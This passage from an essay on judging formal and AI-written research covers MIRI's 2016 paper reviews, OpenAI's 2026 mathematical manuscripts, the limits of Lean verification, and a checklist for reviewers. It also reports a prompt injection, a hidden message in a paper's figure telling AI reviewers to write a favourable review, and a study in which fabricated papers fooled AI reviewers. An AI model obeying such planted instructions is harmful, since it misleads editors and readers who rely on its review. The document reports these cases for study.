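|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about its own proofs | 25% | 65% | 10% | "An important milestone" |
| Logical relations | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not particularly interesting; not extremely impressive |
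| Delayed feedback | 35% | 57% | 8% | Vaguely relevant; adds very little |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Unpublished |

Outsiders wrote five of the published reviews, one of the first paper and two each of the next two. On these odds, Soares should have expected about 0.7 good reviews (0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.08), and he got one. His overall forecast was about right, but the good review was of a paper he had given little chance of getting one. He had expected most readers not to understand that paper, and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorem.

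Fallenstein and Kumar's paper is about a program that replaces itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Each new version must be able to do the same with its own successor. Gödel showed that a consistent logic of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency, so a version can't fully verify a successor that uses the same logic. In the paper's solution, each version assumes that a certain number of extremely large infinite sets exist, and its successor assumes one fewer. A version that assumes n + 1 of them can accept whatever its successor proves by assuming n, so the program can approve any number of updates, up to a limit fixed in advance. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented this in HOL, a formal logic for which proof assistants (software that checks every step of a proof) already existed.

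The outside reviewer understood all this, including what Gödel's theorem does and doesn't forbid. In the reviews Open Philanthropy compiled, the reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer also noticed that the paper included no test of its method on an actual self-updating program, and that it seemed to lack a working checker for proofs inside the logic, which the reviewer thought non-experts might easily miss. Soares agreed with this assessment.

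This review counts against the idea that experts rate MIRI's work poorly simply because it is strange. MIRI thought outsiders were more likely to be baffled by this paper than by any of the others, except perhaps Kosoy's rough draft, but a well-chosen outsider found it clear and valuable. However, the funder had great difficulty finding someone with the right background and ended up with only one outside reviewer. Also, although the paper's purpose was unusual, its methods weren't, since it had appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving. The papers on logical relations and delayed feedback didn't belong to an established field like this, so nobody could be an expert on them in quite the same way.

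The advisers' reviews of the paper show that experts can also separate difficulty from relevance. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual for AI safety because they expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs. If the impressive mathematics had swayed this adviser, the second rating should have been higher. This is only one case, but the adviser did the opposite of Eriksson's participants from the humanities.

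### Half of a result

Soares had also warned the funder that he regarded the papers on logical relations and delayed feedback as a single result. MIRI was interested in the conflict between the two papers' methods. He wrote that someone would have to be "fairly peculiar" to find the delayed-feedback paper really exciting on its own, but he thought a first-rate theorist who saw both would get at least a little excited. The reviewers mostly judged each paper separately.

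One adviser did notice the connection. After listing reasons to doubt the paper on logical relations, the adviser added that it was perhaps more interesting that MIRI had another notion of good reasoning and couldn't reconcile the two. The adviser still wasn't very optimistic but "could imagine that panning out", and it later did, in the form of logical induction. So at least one expert correctly explained what was wrong with a rather unimpressive paper and also identified the most promising thing about it. The overall verdict doesn't show this, because comparing a paper to a graduate student's output leaves out what a problem might lead to.

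MIRI might also have done better with different papers. It had suggested another result, on how agents can learn to predict each other in games, which Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of a good review from outsiders. The funder left it out because it didn't meet other criteria for the review. The funder preferred work by newer staff and wanted to avoid work that MIRI might have done jointly with Christiano, one of the funder's advisers. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the verdict doesn't cover the work that other academics would consider MIRI's best.

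### The argument about what the review measured

The comparison to a graduate student annoyed some of MIRI's supporters. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, called the assessment of MIRI's progress quite unfair. He said he would be ecstatic if he told a bright student to work on AI safety, left them alone for one to three years, and got back something like MIRI's output. He thought the review had measured how impressive the theorems were, whereas he cared whether MIRI was building a useful theory.

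One of the reviewers replied that they also cared a lot about theory-building, and pointed to the reviews as evidence. The outsider who asked why anyone should want the properties in the paper on logical relations was questioning the theory, not the difficulty of the proofs. The specialist in delayed feedback was also questioning the theory, and doubted that the main theorem meant what MIRI claimed on its website, which was that the algorithm eventually gives the right probabilities to every predictable subsequence of observations. The specialist thought that an ordinary method would eventually do as well if the observations all came from one kind of computation, and that if they came from several kinds, the learner would need some information about which kind it was facing. Romer recommends the same check for slippage, which requires someone who understands both the theorem and the claim.

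(Soares answered that the algorithm does get such information, since it sees which program it is being asked about. The specialist could hardly be blamed for not guessing this.)

Cotton-Barratt accepted that the review had been significantly concerned with theory-building. The remaining disagreement, as he described it, was over what to conclude when a group can't explain clearly why its work matters. The work may be valuable but badly explained, or there may not be much to explain. He was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, and the funder was not.

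The reviewer also argued that nobody can judge a definition apart from the theory people can build on it. This seems right, but it means the review came too early to judge the two papers on reasoning about mathematics, because hardly anyone outside MIRI had seen what their definitions would lead to at the time.

A harsher critic found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing for MIRI, since Christiano and Dewey had both worked with it before and Dewey had put in 100 hours. The critic thought that if even Dewey remained unconvinced, MIRI was probably working on the wrong problems, and that blaming misunderstanding made it look more like a mystical tradition than a research group.

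MIRI said there had been real misunderstandings. It had given the delayed-feedback paper an 8% chance of a good outside review and the paper on logical relations a 20% chance, and by this it meant that neither paper was much evidence about its abilities. The funder thought MIRI meant that outside reviewers couldn't judge such papers but the funder's own advisers could, so it gave weight to the advisers' reviews. Dewey's notes on what he had learned by halfway through the process also showed many places where he had seriously misunderstood MIRI.

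The critic dismissed this explanation too quickly, because Dewey's notes are fairly specific evidence for it. But it helps MIRI less than it might seem to. Few readers will ever spend 100 hours on a group's work with its researchers there to answer questions. If that isn't enough, outsiders can't yet evaluate the work or distinguish it from work that is merely confused. By Romer's standard, the author is responsible for fixing this.

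### After logical induction

MIRI released logical induction in September 2016, soon after the funder had made its decision. Dewey was still skeptical in 2017. He thought this line of research had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if it matured while little other alignment research was done, and about a 10% chance given the other approaches he expected people to pursue. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of ideal reasoning to fix a problem in a working AI system, and he thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

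Dewey considered whether reviewers had disliked the work because MIRI wrote unlike academics and didn't belong to their world. If so, he would have expected their reviews to be less accurate and more dismissive across the board. He judged that they mostly described the papers' questions and conclusions correctly, and some found Fallenstein and Kumar's paper impressive. This is a good argument against prejudice but a weaker one against unfamiliarity, because a reviewer can summarise a paper accurately and still not see why anyone would ask the question. Several of these reviewers said roughly that about themselves. One adviser thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the paper on logical relations because they hadn't understood the result.

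Dewey treated MIRI's decision theory differently. It too had won fewer supporters among professionals than he expected of good work, but here he blamed poor communication and social factors, partly because a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work thought well of it. He had also seen no good objections to it; MacAskill published his in 2019. Whether Dewey took a lack of enthusiasm as evidence against a theory therefore depended largely on whether he could find a few experts he trusted who liked it. That isn't unreasonable, but it makes the verdict depend a lot on which experts he trusted.

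The 2016 review wasn't designed to separate weak work from unfamiliar work. To do that, the funder would have had to give the same reviewers some anonymised papers of known quality, including strong ones from unfamiliar fields and weak ones with impressive notation. At least some of the outside reviewers knew they were reading MIRI's work, and one said that they had already looked at two or three of its other papers, "not very carefully", with much the same reaction. Reviewers were good at catching ordinary defects, such as gaps in proofs, missing examples and unrealistic assumptions, when the right specialist was reading. They also recognised strong work in a field with established methods. Apart from one who had a good hunch, the advisers had no basis for judging whether an odd problem would lead anywhere.

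Late in 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before, although most of Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical. One main reason for the increase was a very positive review of logical induction by a well-regarded machine-learning researcher. Logical induction was the only result that no outside reviewer had been able to see in 2016.

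## Mathematics written by AI systems

Open Philanthropy needed a dozen experts to review four papers in 2016. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly the work of an AI model it had not released. They cover 372 problems or groups of related problems, in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in one manuscript, and the other two depended on that manuscript.

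According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. An average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which the paper prices very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

Romer expected mathiness to spread because real mathematics takes more work than an imitation of it. AI systems now make both easy to produce. Readers can no longer assume that someone who presents a long, correct proof has spent months on the subject and probably understands it. Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't make a theorem any more relevant to a paper's main claim.

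### What a proof assistant checks

About 42% of the main results came with code in Lean, a proof assistant. Once the definitions, statement and proof are written in Lean's formal language, the software checks that every step follows. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, but anyone can search the code for it. If the code contains no "sorry" and no extra axioms, readers don't have to trust the author about the steps, whether the author is a person or a machine.

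Checking proofs in Lean is a big improvement on ordinary refereeing. Lean would have rejected the faulty steps that several expert readers missed in Lucas's 2009 proof and in MIRI's delayed-feedback paper.

Lean doesn't check that the formal statement means what the prose says. Suppose a paper describes an overseer that reviews an AI system's plans, and makes three assumptions:

- The overseer approves every useful plan.
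- The overseer never approves a dangerous plan.
- Some plan is both useful and dangerous.

The paper then proves that the system never causes harm. The proof takes the plan from the third assumption and notes that the overseer both approves it and doesn't. Anything follows from this contradiction, including the theorem. Lean would accept this proof, but it would also accept a proof from the same assumptions that the system always causes harm. The theorem is vacuous because no overseer can satisfy all three assumptions. But each assumption sounds reasonable, and the conflict would be much harder to see in a paper with thirty definitions.

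A statement can also go wrong because of a convention in the software. Lean's standard mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero. Using Piketty and Zucman's formula, W/Y = s/g, with a saving rate of 10%, Lean can verify that the ratio of wealth to income is at most 10 whenever growth is zero or at least 1%. An economist would take this to mean that wealth stays modest in an economy that doesn't grow, but the formula implies that the ratio rises without limit as growth falls towards zero.

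Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This check is manageable for a famous conjecture, because experts already agree on what it means. They only need to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the whole proof.

### A verified theorem and an unverified paper

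Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It published a paper and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two don't match.

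They first show how this can happen with an example from school algebra. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean therefore verified the claim, but anyone who took this as a check on the original argument would have been misled.

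In the Navier–Stokes work, one mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code concerns a lemma that recovers a function from information about how it changes in one direction. The written proof splits the function into waves. Recovering a wave of frequency k can enlarge it by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and each extra bounded derivative of the input reduces it by the same factor. With four extra derivatives, the waves shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. The closest Lean theorem uses a sum with a fourth power, so it needs five extra derivatives and is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version of a bound includes a quantity absent from the written one, and neither bound clearly implies the other.

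Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. The article also reports OpenAI's statement that its models may have found two proofs. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can probably rely on the code, but one who wants to use the paper's four-derivative lemma in other work still has to check it by hand.

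Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from prose into formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the alignment papers that cite Rice's theorem, they are talking about a single method that works in every case. Two people can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### What mathematicians made of the release

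Some reactions to the October manuscripts were ecstatic. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers, who wrote that a human who had produced the result on the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal". Andrew Sutherland of MIT was more cautious. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without Lean code, which are more than half. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Those attempts might show how often it writes a convincing proof of something false.

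Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his area, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The overall figure of 42% can therefore be a poor guide to any particular field.

The complaints about the writing are more relevant to mathiness. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite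 problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it out as a journal editor.

An unreadable proof may still be correct, so unreadability isn't mathiness in Romer's sense. But readers usually guard against mathiness by comparing the sentences with the formulas, and they can't do this if they can't read the formulas. If only a paper's abstract is readable, they have to trust its account of what the theorem means.

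Claims that a result is new can also be wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found answers that were already published. The website that lists the problems had marked them "open", which its owner, Thomas Bloom, used to mean only that he didn't know of a solution. The manager took "open" to mean that nobody had solved them, a slippage in meaning that no proof assistant could have caught.

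The problem recurred in a milder form in August 2026, though the mathematical results were stronger. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on long-standing problems and said the tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000 in total. The mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers had already made progress on one of the problems, though they seemed to have been left out of the press release. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas in the paper itself, and blamed the "big PR machine".

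### Forty hours a month

Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a month for checking papers and needs 10 hours for each, so she can check four. If five papers arrive each month, she can check 80% of them. If AI systems help authors write 50 a month, she can check 8%.

Suppose five of the 50 papers come from the same careful authors as before, and she has no quick way to recognise them. If she picks papers at random, she now reads an average of 0.4 of their papers a month instead of four. The chance that she reads any one of their papers properly has fallen from four in five to less than one in twelve, although these authors have done nothing differently. Romer's market for lemons drives out good work in this way, and it does so here even if many of the other 45 papers are correct, as long as they are less worth reading than the five.

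If each paper took ten hours to check, which is optimistic for research mathematics, one such reviewer would need nearly eight years to check one paper for each of OpenAI's 372 groups of results.

In practice, reviewers look at who sent a paper when deciding whether to read it, as Bauerschmidt's remark about emails from strangers suggests. Mathematicians have given the October manuscripts their attention at least partly because OpenAI published them. This saves reviewers time, but it lets people trust a famous name instead of checking the work, and it makes it harder for unknown authors with good ideas to get read. Agent foundations depends on such authors more than most fields do, since much of it comes from small groups outside universities.

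An alternative is to check proofs before publishing them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. In late October, OpenAI went further with its claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. This spares other people from reading an unchecked proof, but nobody else can look for mistakes until the committee publishes it.

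### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could also review papers. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily they can be fooled. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers about experiments that nobody had run, and three other models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. Jiang and colleagues set two pass marks using the scores that the same three models had given to 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The stricter mark was meant to match the conference's acceptance rate of 32%. Papers above the lower mark had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by human reviewers.

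| Instruction to GPT-5 | Accepted, stricter mark | Accepted, lower mark | A reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerate the gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Add impressive statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| Pick favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

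The papers with a hidden gap in a proof are the most relevant here. At the stricter acceptance threshold, the AI reviewers accepted them about as often as the conference accepts real papers. The strictest of the three reviewers, o3, flagged 26% of them for integrity concerns but still gave 41% of the flagged papers a passing score. An integrity concern doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer found the gap, so these figures don't show how well the models checked proofs.

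Jiang and colleagues then asked the models to pick out the fabricated papers from a mix of 50 real and 50 fabricated ones. o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers, but also 84% of the real ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 24% of the fabricated papers and 12% of the real ones. A reviewer with 40 hours a month wouldn't save much time by using either model.

*BadScientist* also contains a theorem that illustrates the difference between a proof and a claim. Jiang and colleagues prove that the chance of "misclassification" falls exponentially as more independent reviewers score a paper. In the proof, misclassification means that the panel's average score falls on the other side of the pass mark from its reviewers' long-run average. If all three models always give a high score to a paper with a broken proof, the misclassification rate is therefore zero. The theorem also assumes that the reviewers judge independently,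 while models trained in similar ways may well miss the same things. The paper's main finding, a count of accepted papers, does not depend on the theorem. To their credit, Jiang and colleagues say that sound mathematics for combining scores did not make the reviewers any good at checking integrity.

The three reviewer models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and they couldn't search the literature or run code. The experiment also had no human reviewers for comparison. It shows that a cheap panel of 2025 models was easy to fool, but current models may do considerably better.

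Even when models improve, some authors will still try to manipulate them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with a message to AI reviewers hidden in one of its figures. The message, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, was an instruction to write a favourable review. The publisher retracted the paper after someone found the message in a preprint.

### When checking gets cheaper too

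The lemons argument assumes that checking a paper still takes ten hours. If AI systems cut this to one hour, the reviewer can check 40 of the 50 papers, or 80% of them, as before.

According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI says that its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean, about a sixth of the total time. Individual mathematicians can also use AI to formalise mathematics on a smaller scale. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) presents code that its author prepared and checked with the help of ChatGPT and Claude.

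AI systems can also help with interpretation. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the four-derivative lemma with its Lean version. In 3 minutes and 24 seconds, it found the mismatch and traced it to a line in each proof. This is impressive, but they had told the model which lemma worried them. Finding the same mismatch in a long paper and its code without a hint would be a harder test.

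AI can sometimes save work in reading the literature. The Erdős episode embarrassed OpenAI, but GPT-5 had found papers that the owner of a specialist website had missed. The same skill could make it much easier to build a dictionary between new terms and old ones. Maxim Topaz and colleagues used AI in an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, more than any team of people could have checked by hand. In the audit, which Retraction Watch also describes, they found that about one in 277 papers from early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

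In each of these successes, someone can easily confirm the answer. A person can look up whether a cited paper exists, or compare two inequalities once a model has put them side by side. A model's overall opinion is harder to check. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's best-known results, the model called it "a serious hallucination". She would need an expert to find out whether that is a useful warning or a false alarm.

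OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error behind the three withdrawals, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. If the audit found the error within a day of publication, OpenAI could presumably have run it before publishing. Easy checks only help if someone does them, and authors have less reason to do them than readers do.

How much time the reviewer saves depends on which part of her work gets faster. If she spends six of the ten hours on the proof and four on what the symbols mean and whether the theorem supports the paper's claim, a complete Lean proof saves her the six hours on the proof.

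| Hours per check | Papers checked per month | Share of 5 | Share of 50 | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 80% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 10 | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 40 | 100% | 80% | 8% |

If proof-checking takes none of her time, she covers 20% of 50 papers, up from 8% but still far below 80%. To get back to 80%, she also needs help with interpretation, and if submissions grow to 500, she needs ten times as much help again. The split of six hours for proof-checking and four for interpretation is invented. Automated proof-checking would save her a larger share of the work on a paper with a hard proof in a settled field than on one with an easy proof and unfamiliar definitions.

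### Theorems about alignment

Alignment theory is mostly on the unfavourable side of that split. Other people had written the statements of the problems OpenAI gave its model, often decades earlier, so a proof answers a question mathematicians already understood. Alignment researchers usually choose the definitions as well as the theorem. An AI system that can prove nearly anything provable can also help them adjust the definition of "aligned" until the desired theorem follows. The resulting theorem might pass every check in Lean and be no more informative than the theorem about the overseer.

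The words "formally verified" would then serve the same purpose as extra equations did for Lipton's postdoc. They are accurate, but a reader who doesn't know what Lean checks will probably assume they cover the paper's claims about real systems. Nobody seems to have repeated Eriksson's experiment with a Lean certificate in place of the meaningless equation, but there is little reason to expect readers to be more careful with a certificate.

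Software for producing such papers already exists. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, describe a system of 23 specialised AI agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, with an emphasis on machine-learning theory. They estimate that producing a solid theory paper with ordinary AI tools takes about a thousand prompts, and they want to reduce this to ten. They cite the literature on mathiness and try to build its lessons into the system. One agent argues for practical questions and another for rigour. In its stricter modes, the system also checks the record that links each claim to its support.

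They acknowledge that none of this can certify that a paper is correct or new, and they leave the researcher to check both. They also explain why theory is hard to automate well. A program that trains a model for five minutes gets a score at the end, but the value of a theoretical idea may not become clear for years, and any score that stands in for it is easy to game.

They also observed that when the agents working on theory and those working on experiments shared too much, the two groups adopted the same framing and inherited each other's blind spots. The agents did better work when they exchanged information only at fixed points. If this holds more generally, a model that helped write a paper is a poor choice to review it, and a different model with the same background may not be much better.

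AI systems that prove theorems quickly could still help alignment theory. A theorist with a new definition of "goal" could ask a model to look for a trivial object that satisfies it, or for a contradiction among the assumptions, and get an answer the same afternoon. A model might have found the flaw in Armstrong's first proposal for an agent that doesn't care about its off switch within a day. But defenders of formal work argue that finding the right theorem is harder than proving it. If they are right, AI systems have so far sped up only the easier part.

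## How a reviewer can test a formal proposal

A reviewer with ten hours for a paper shouldn't start with the proof. Checking it usually takes longer than anything else, and a correct proof is no help if the theorem has no bearing on the paper's claim. She should start with the cheapest questions and go on to the proof only if the answers are good enough. In rough order of cost, she can:

1. Restate the main claim without symbols.
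2. Ask for one worked example.
3. Ask what the definitions forbid.
4. Look for an older name for the idea.
5. Delete the theorem and see which conclusions fall.
6. Check the proof.

Suppose she needs four hours for the first five steps and six for the proof, and the first five steps let her reject half of all papers. She then spends an average of 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 hours on each. If she checks proofs first and rejects only a fifth of papers that way, the average is 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2 hours. In a month of 40 hours she gets through nearly six papers with the first method and just over four with the second. (A complete Lean proof changes the order, because running it takes minutes, but she still has to do the other five steps.)

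| Step | What she can find | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the claim | A truism, or a conclusion much bigger than the theorem | A clear, interesting claim that is false |
| Worked example | A quantity that nobody knows how to supply | Failures outside the case the author picked |
| What is forbidden | Empty notation | Precise definitions of the wrong thing |
| Older name | A notational variant, and old objections to it | Work in a field she has never read |
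| Delete the theorem | A spurious theorem | A false assumption that the conclusion needs |
| Check the proof | Errors and gaps | Any mismatch between the theorem and the prose |

The search for an older name depends most on the reviewer's expertise. Only a specialist could have told MIRI in 2016 that several papers already covered unbounded delays. The restatement depends least on expertise, since the reviewer can ask the author to write it and then compare it with the theorem.

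### An invented proposal

The following proposal is invented, and simpler than most real ones. A history h is everything that happens after somebody switches an agent on, and P(h) is the probability of that history given how the agent behaves. The authors introduce a function V, which they call "true human value", and define the agent's alignment as its expected value:

A(P) = Σ P(h) V(h)

The sum covers all histories. Their theorem is about mixing two agents. If P and Q are the distributions over histories that the two agents produce, and we run the first with probability λ and the second otherwise, then

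A(λP + (1 − λ)Q) = λA(P) + (1 − λ)A(Q)

Alignment is therefore "linear in the distribution over histories". The authors conclude that engineers who maximise A will get an aligned agent.

Stated without symbols, the main claim is that an agent is aligned to the extent that it brings about what people truly value, so an agent that does this as much as possible is as aligned as possible. Nobody would disagree with that, which is a bad sign. A busy reviewer could send the paper back at this point, but the other steps show more precisely what is wrong with it.

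Suppose a household robot can dust slowly, or dust quickly and break a vase, and V is 8 for the first history and 2 for the second. A robot that tosses a coin between them then has an alignment of 5, as the theorem requires. But the theorem would also hold if the two values were swapped. The paper leaves V undefined, because it gives no method for finding either number and doesn't explain whose values count if the owner loved the vase and her husband hated it.

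Since V could be any function, a reviewer can set it to 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, which makes every agent perfectly aligned. Fixing V would help, but the definition would still give the same alignment to a robot that always achieves a value of 5 and one that tosses a coin between 8 and 2. Many people who work on safety would want to call the first robot better aligned because it avoids the worst case, and the definition rules that out. The paper could build this caution into V, but it would have to explain how.

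The older name for A is expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, they choose as though maximising the expected value of some function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the formula from conditions that a reader can dispute, whereas the invented paper starts from the formula. Its lemma is the linearity of expectation, which is in any probability textbook, and the proof consists of multiplying out a bracket.

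Deleting the theorem doesn't weaken the conclusion, because the authors never use linearity to reach it. They defined alignment as A, so their conclusion that the agent with the highest A is the most aligned only restates the definition.

That leaves the proof, which is valid as long as the sums are finite, but they might not be. If the possible histories have values 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each history adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A reviewer who had started with the proof might have spotted this, asked the authors to assume that V is bounded, and recommended the corrected paper.

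### The same idea as honest early work

The authors could keep their formula and claim less for it. Their abstract might then read:

> We score an agent by the expected utility of the histories it produces. We do not know how to define the utility function V for real people. We ask whether a designer could learn V from ratings, and give an example with three histories in which no number of ratings is enough because the rater never finds out about the damage. We assume that only averages matter, which may be wrong.

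The example takes one small table:

| History | Rating | V |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| It dusts slowly | 8 | 8 |
| It dusts quickly and hides the broken vase | 9 | 2 |

The rater likes a quick job and doesn't notice that the vase is missing, so a robot that maximises her ratings will hide the vase. A thousand more ratings won't change this, because she would give the same 9 every time.

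This mathematics is even easier than the original, and the authors should cite others who have described similar failures. But the result rules out a claim that somebody might have believed, that enough ratings will always reveal V. It also raises questions for further study, such as how much the rater has to see. V is still undefined, but the reader now knows that, and the result about ratings depends only on the three values in the table.

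Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" For example, they say reviewers should prefer a paper with one simple idea that improves performance, plus two negative results, to a paper that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas. The second paper may seem to contain more work, but it lacks the tests that would show readers which of the three ideas matters.

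In the invented case, the original is worse than the rewrite. If a reviewer would have accepted the original but rejects the rewrite as too simple or too full of doubts, the authors have a reason to put the lemma back and take the doubts out.

### Combining imperfect tests

Real proposals are seldom this bad, and a reviewer will sometimes get a step wrong. Suppose that 30% of proposals are sound, and that a test passes 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Suppose also that further tests are equally good and independent, meaning that a sound proposal's chance of passing one doesn't depend on how it did on the others, and likewise for an unsound one. Out of 1,000 proposals:

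| Tests passed | Sound proposals left | Unsound proposals left | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One | 270 | 210 | 56% |
| Two | 243 | 63 | 79% |
| Three | 219 | 19 | 92% |
| Six | 159 | about 1 | over 99% |

Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3. The odds start at 3 to 7, rise to 9 to 7 after one pass, and reach 27 to 7 after two. So a few mediocre tests can together be as informative as one good test.

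The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. In the invented proposal, one undefined function spoiled the restatement, the example and the list of forbidden cases, so a reviewer who counted three failures would be counting the same fault three times. Passes can also share a cause, since someone who writes well can produce a clear restatement and a neat example for a bad idea. Suppose an unsound proposal that has passed one test passes the next 70% of the time instead of 30%. After the second test, 147 unsound proposals remain beside the 243 sound ones, so 62% are sound, hardly better than after one test.

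Using the same reviewer for every step makes this worse, because a misunderstanding at the start will affect all her answers. A second reviewer helps only if the two work independently. The Alignment Journal, a new journal mainly for theoretical work, expects to give reviewers an AI-written report on each paper, but only after they have submitted their own reviews, so that they don't all anchor on it.

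AI reviews might be useful here because AI systems and people seem to make different mistakes. The same post by the Alignment Journal describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one AI review costing less than a dollar. In a survey afterwards, 46.6% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to catch, 49.4% said it had missed things that people would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. The AI was good at finding technical errors but weak at judging novelty and significance. That suggests using it to check the proof and the forbidden cases, and being more careful with its opinion on whether an idea matters.

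Authors will also adapt once they know the tests. They can choose the one example that works, name a forbidden case that nobody cares about, and add a table of older terms that leaves out the awkward one. An AI system can do this for them in minutes. If 80% of unsound proposals now pass a test that most of them used to fail, a pass raises the chance that a proposal is sound only from 30% to 33%.

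The reviewer can make this harder by choosing the example herself after reading the paper. For the robot, she might ask what V is when the owner and her husband disagree. Some adaptation is welcome anyway, because an author who works out what his definitions forbid learns something about his theory, even if he does it only to get past the reviewer.

### False alarms

In the table above, a funder who insists on two passes rejects 57 of the 300 sound proposals, and one who insists on six rejects 141. So a reviewer should usually ask about a failed step before rejecting the proposal. When a reviewer complained in 2016 that MIRI's paper on logical relations had no natural examples, Soares gave a good one in his reply.

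Lipton and Steinhardt worry that tired reviewers with a checklist reward formulaic papers over more ambitious ones that don't fit the template. The six steps are also a checklist, so it is safer to use them to decide what to ask next than to score a paper out of six.

A reviewer is most likely to misjudge a sound paper when its notation is unfamiliar, its proofs are easy or its author is an outsider. None of the six steps involves judging these features, but they can still influence the reviewer's answers.

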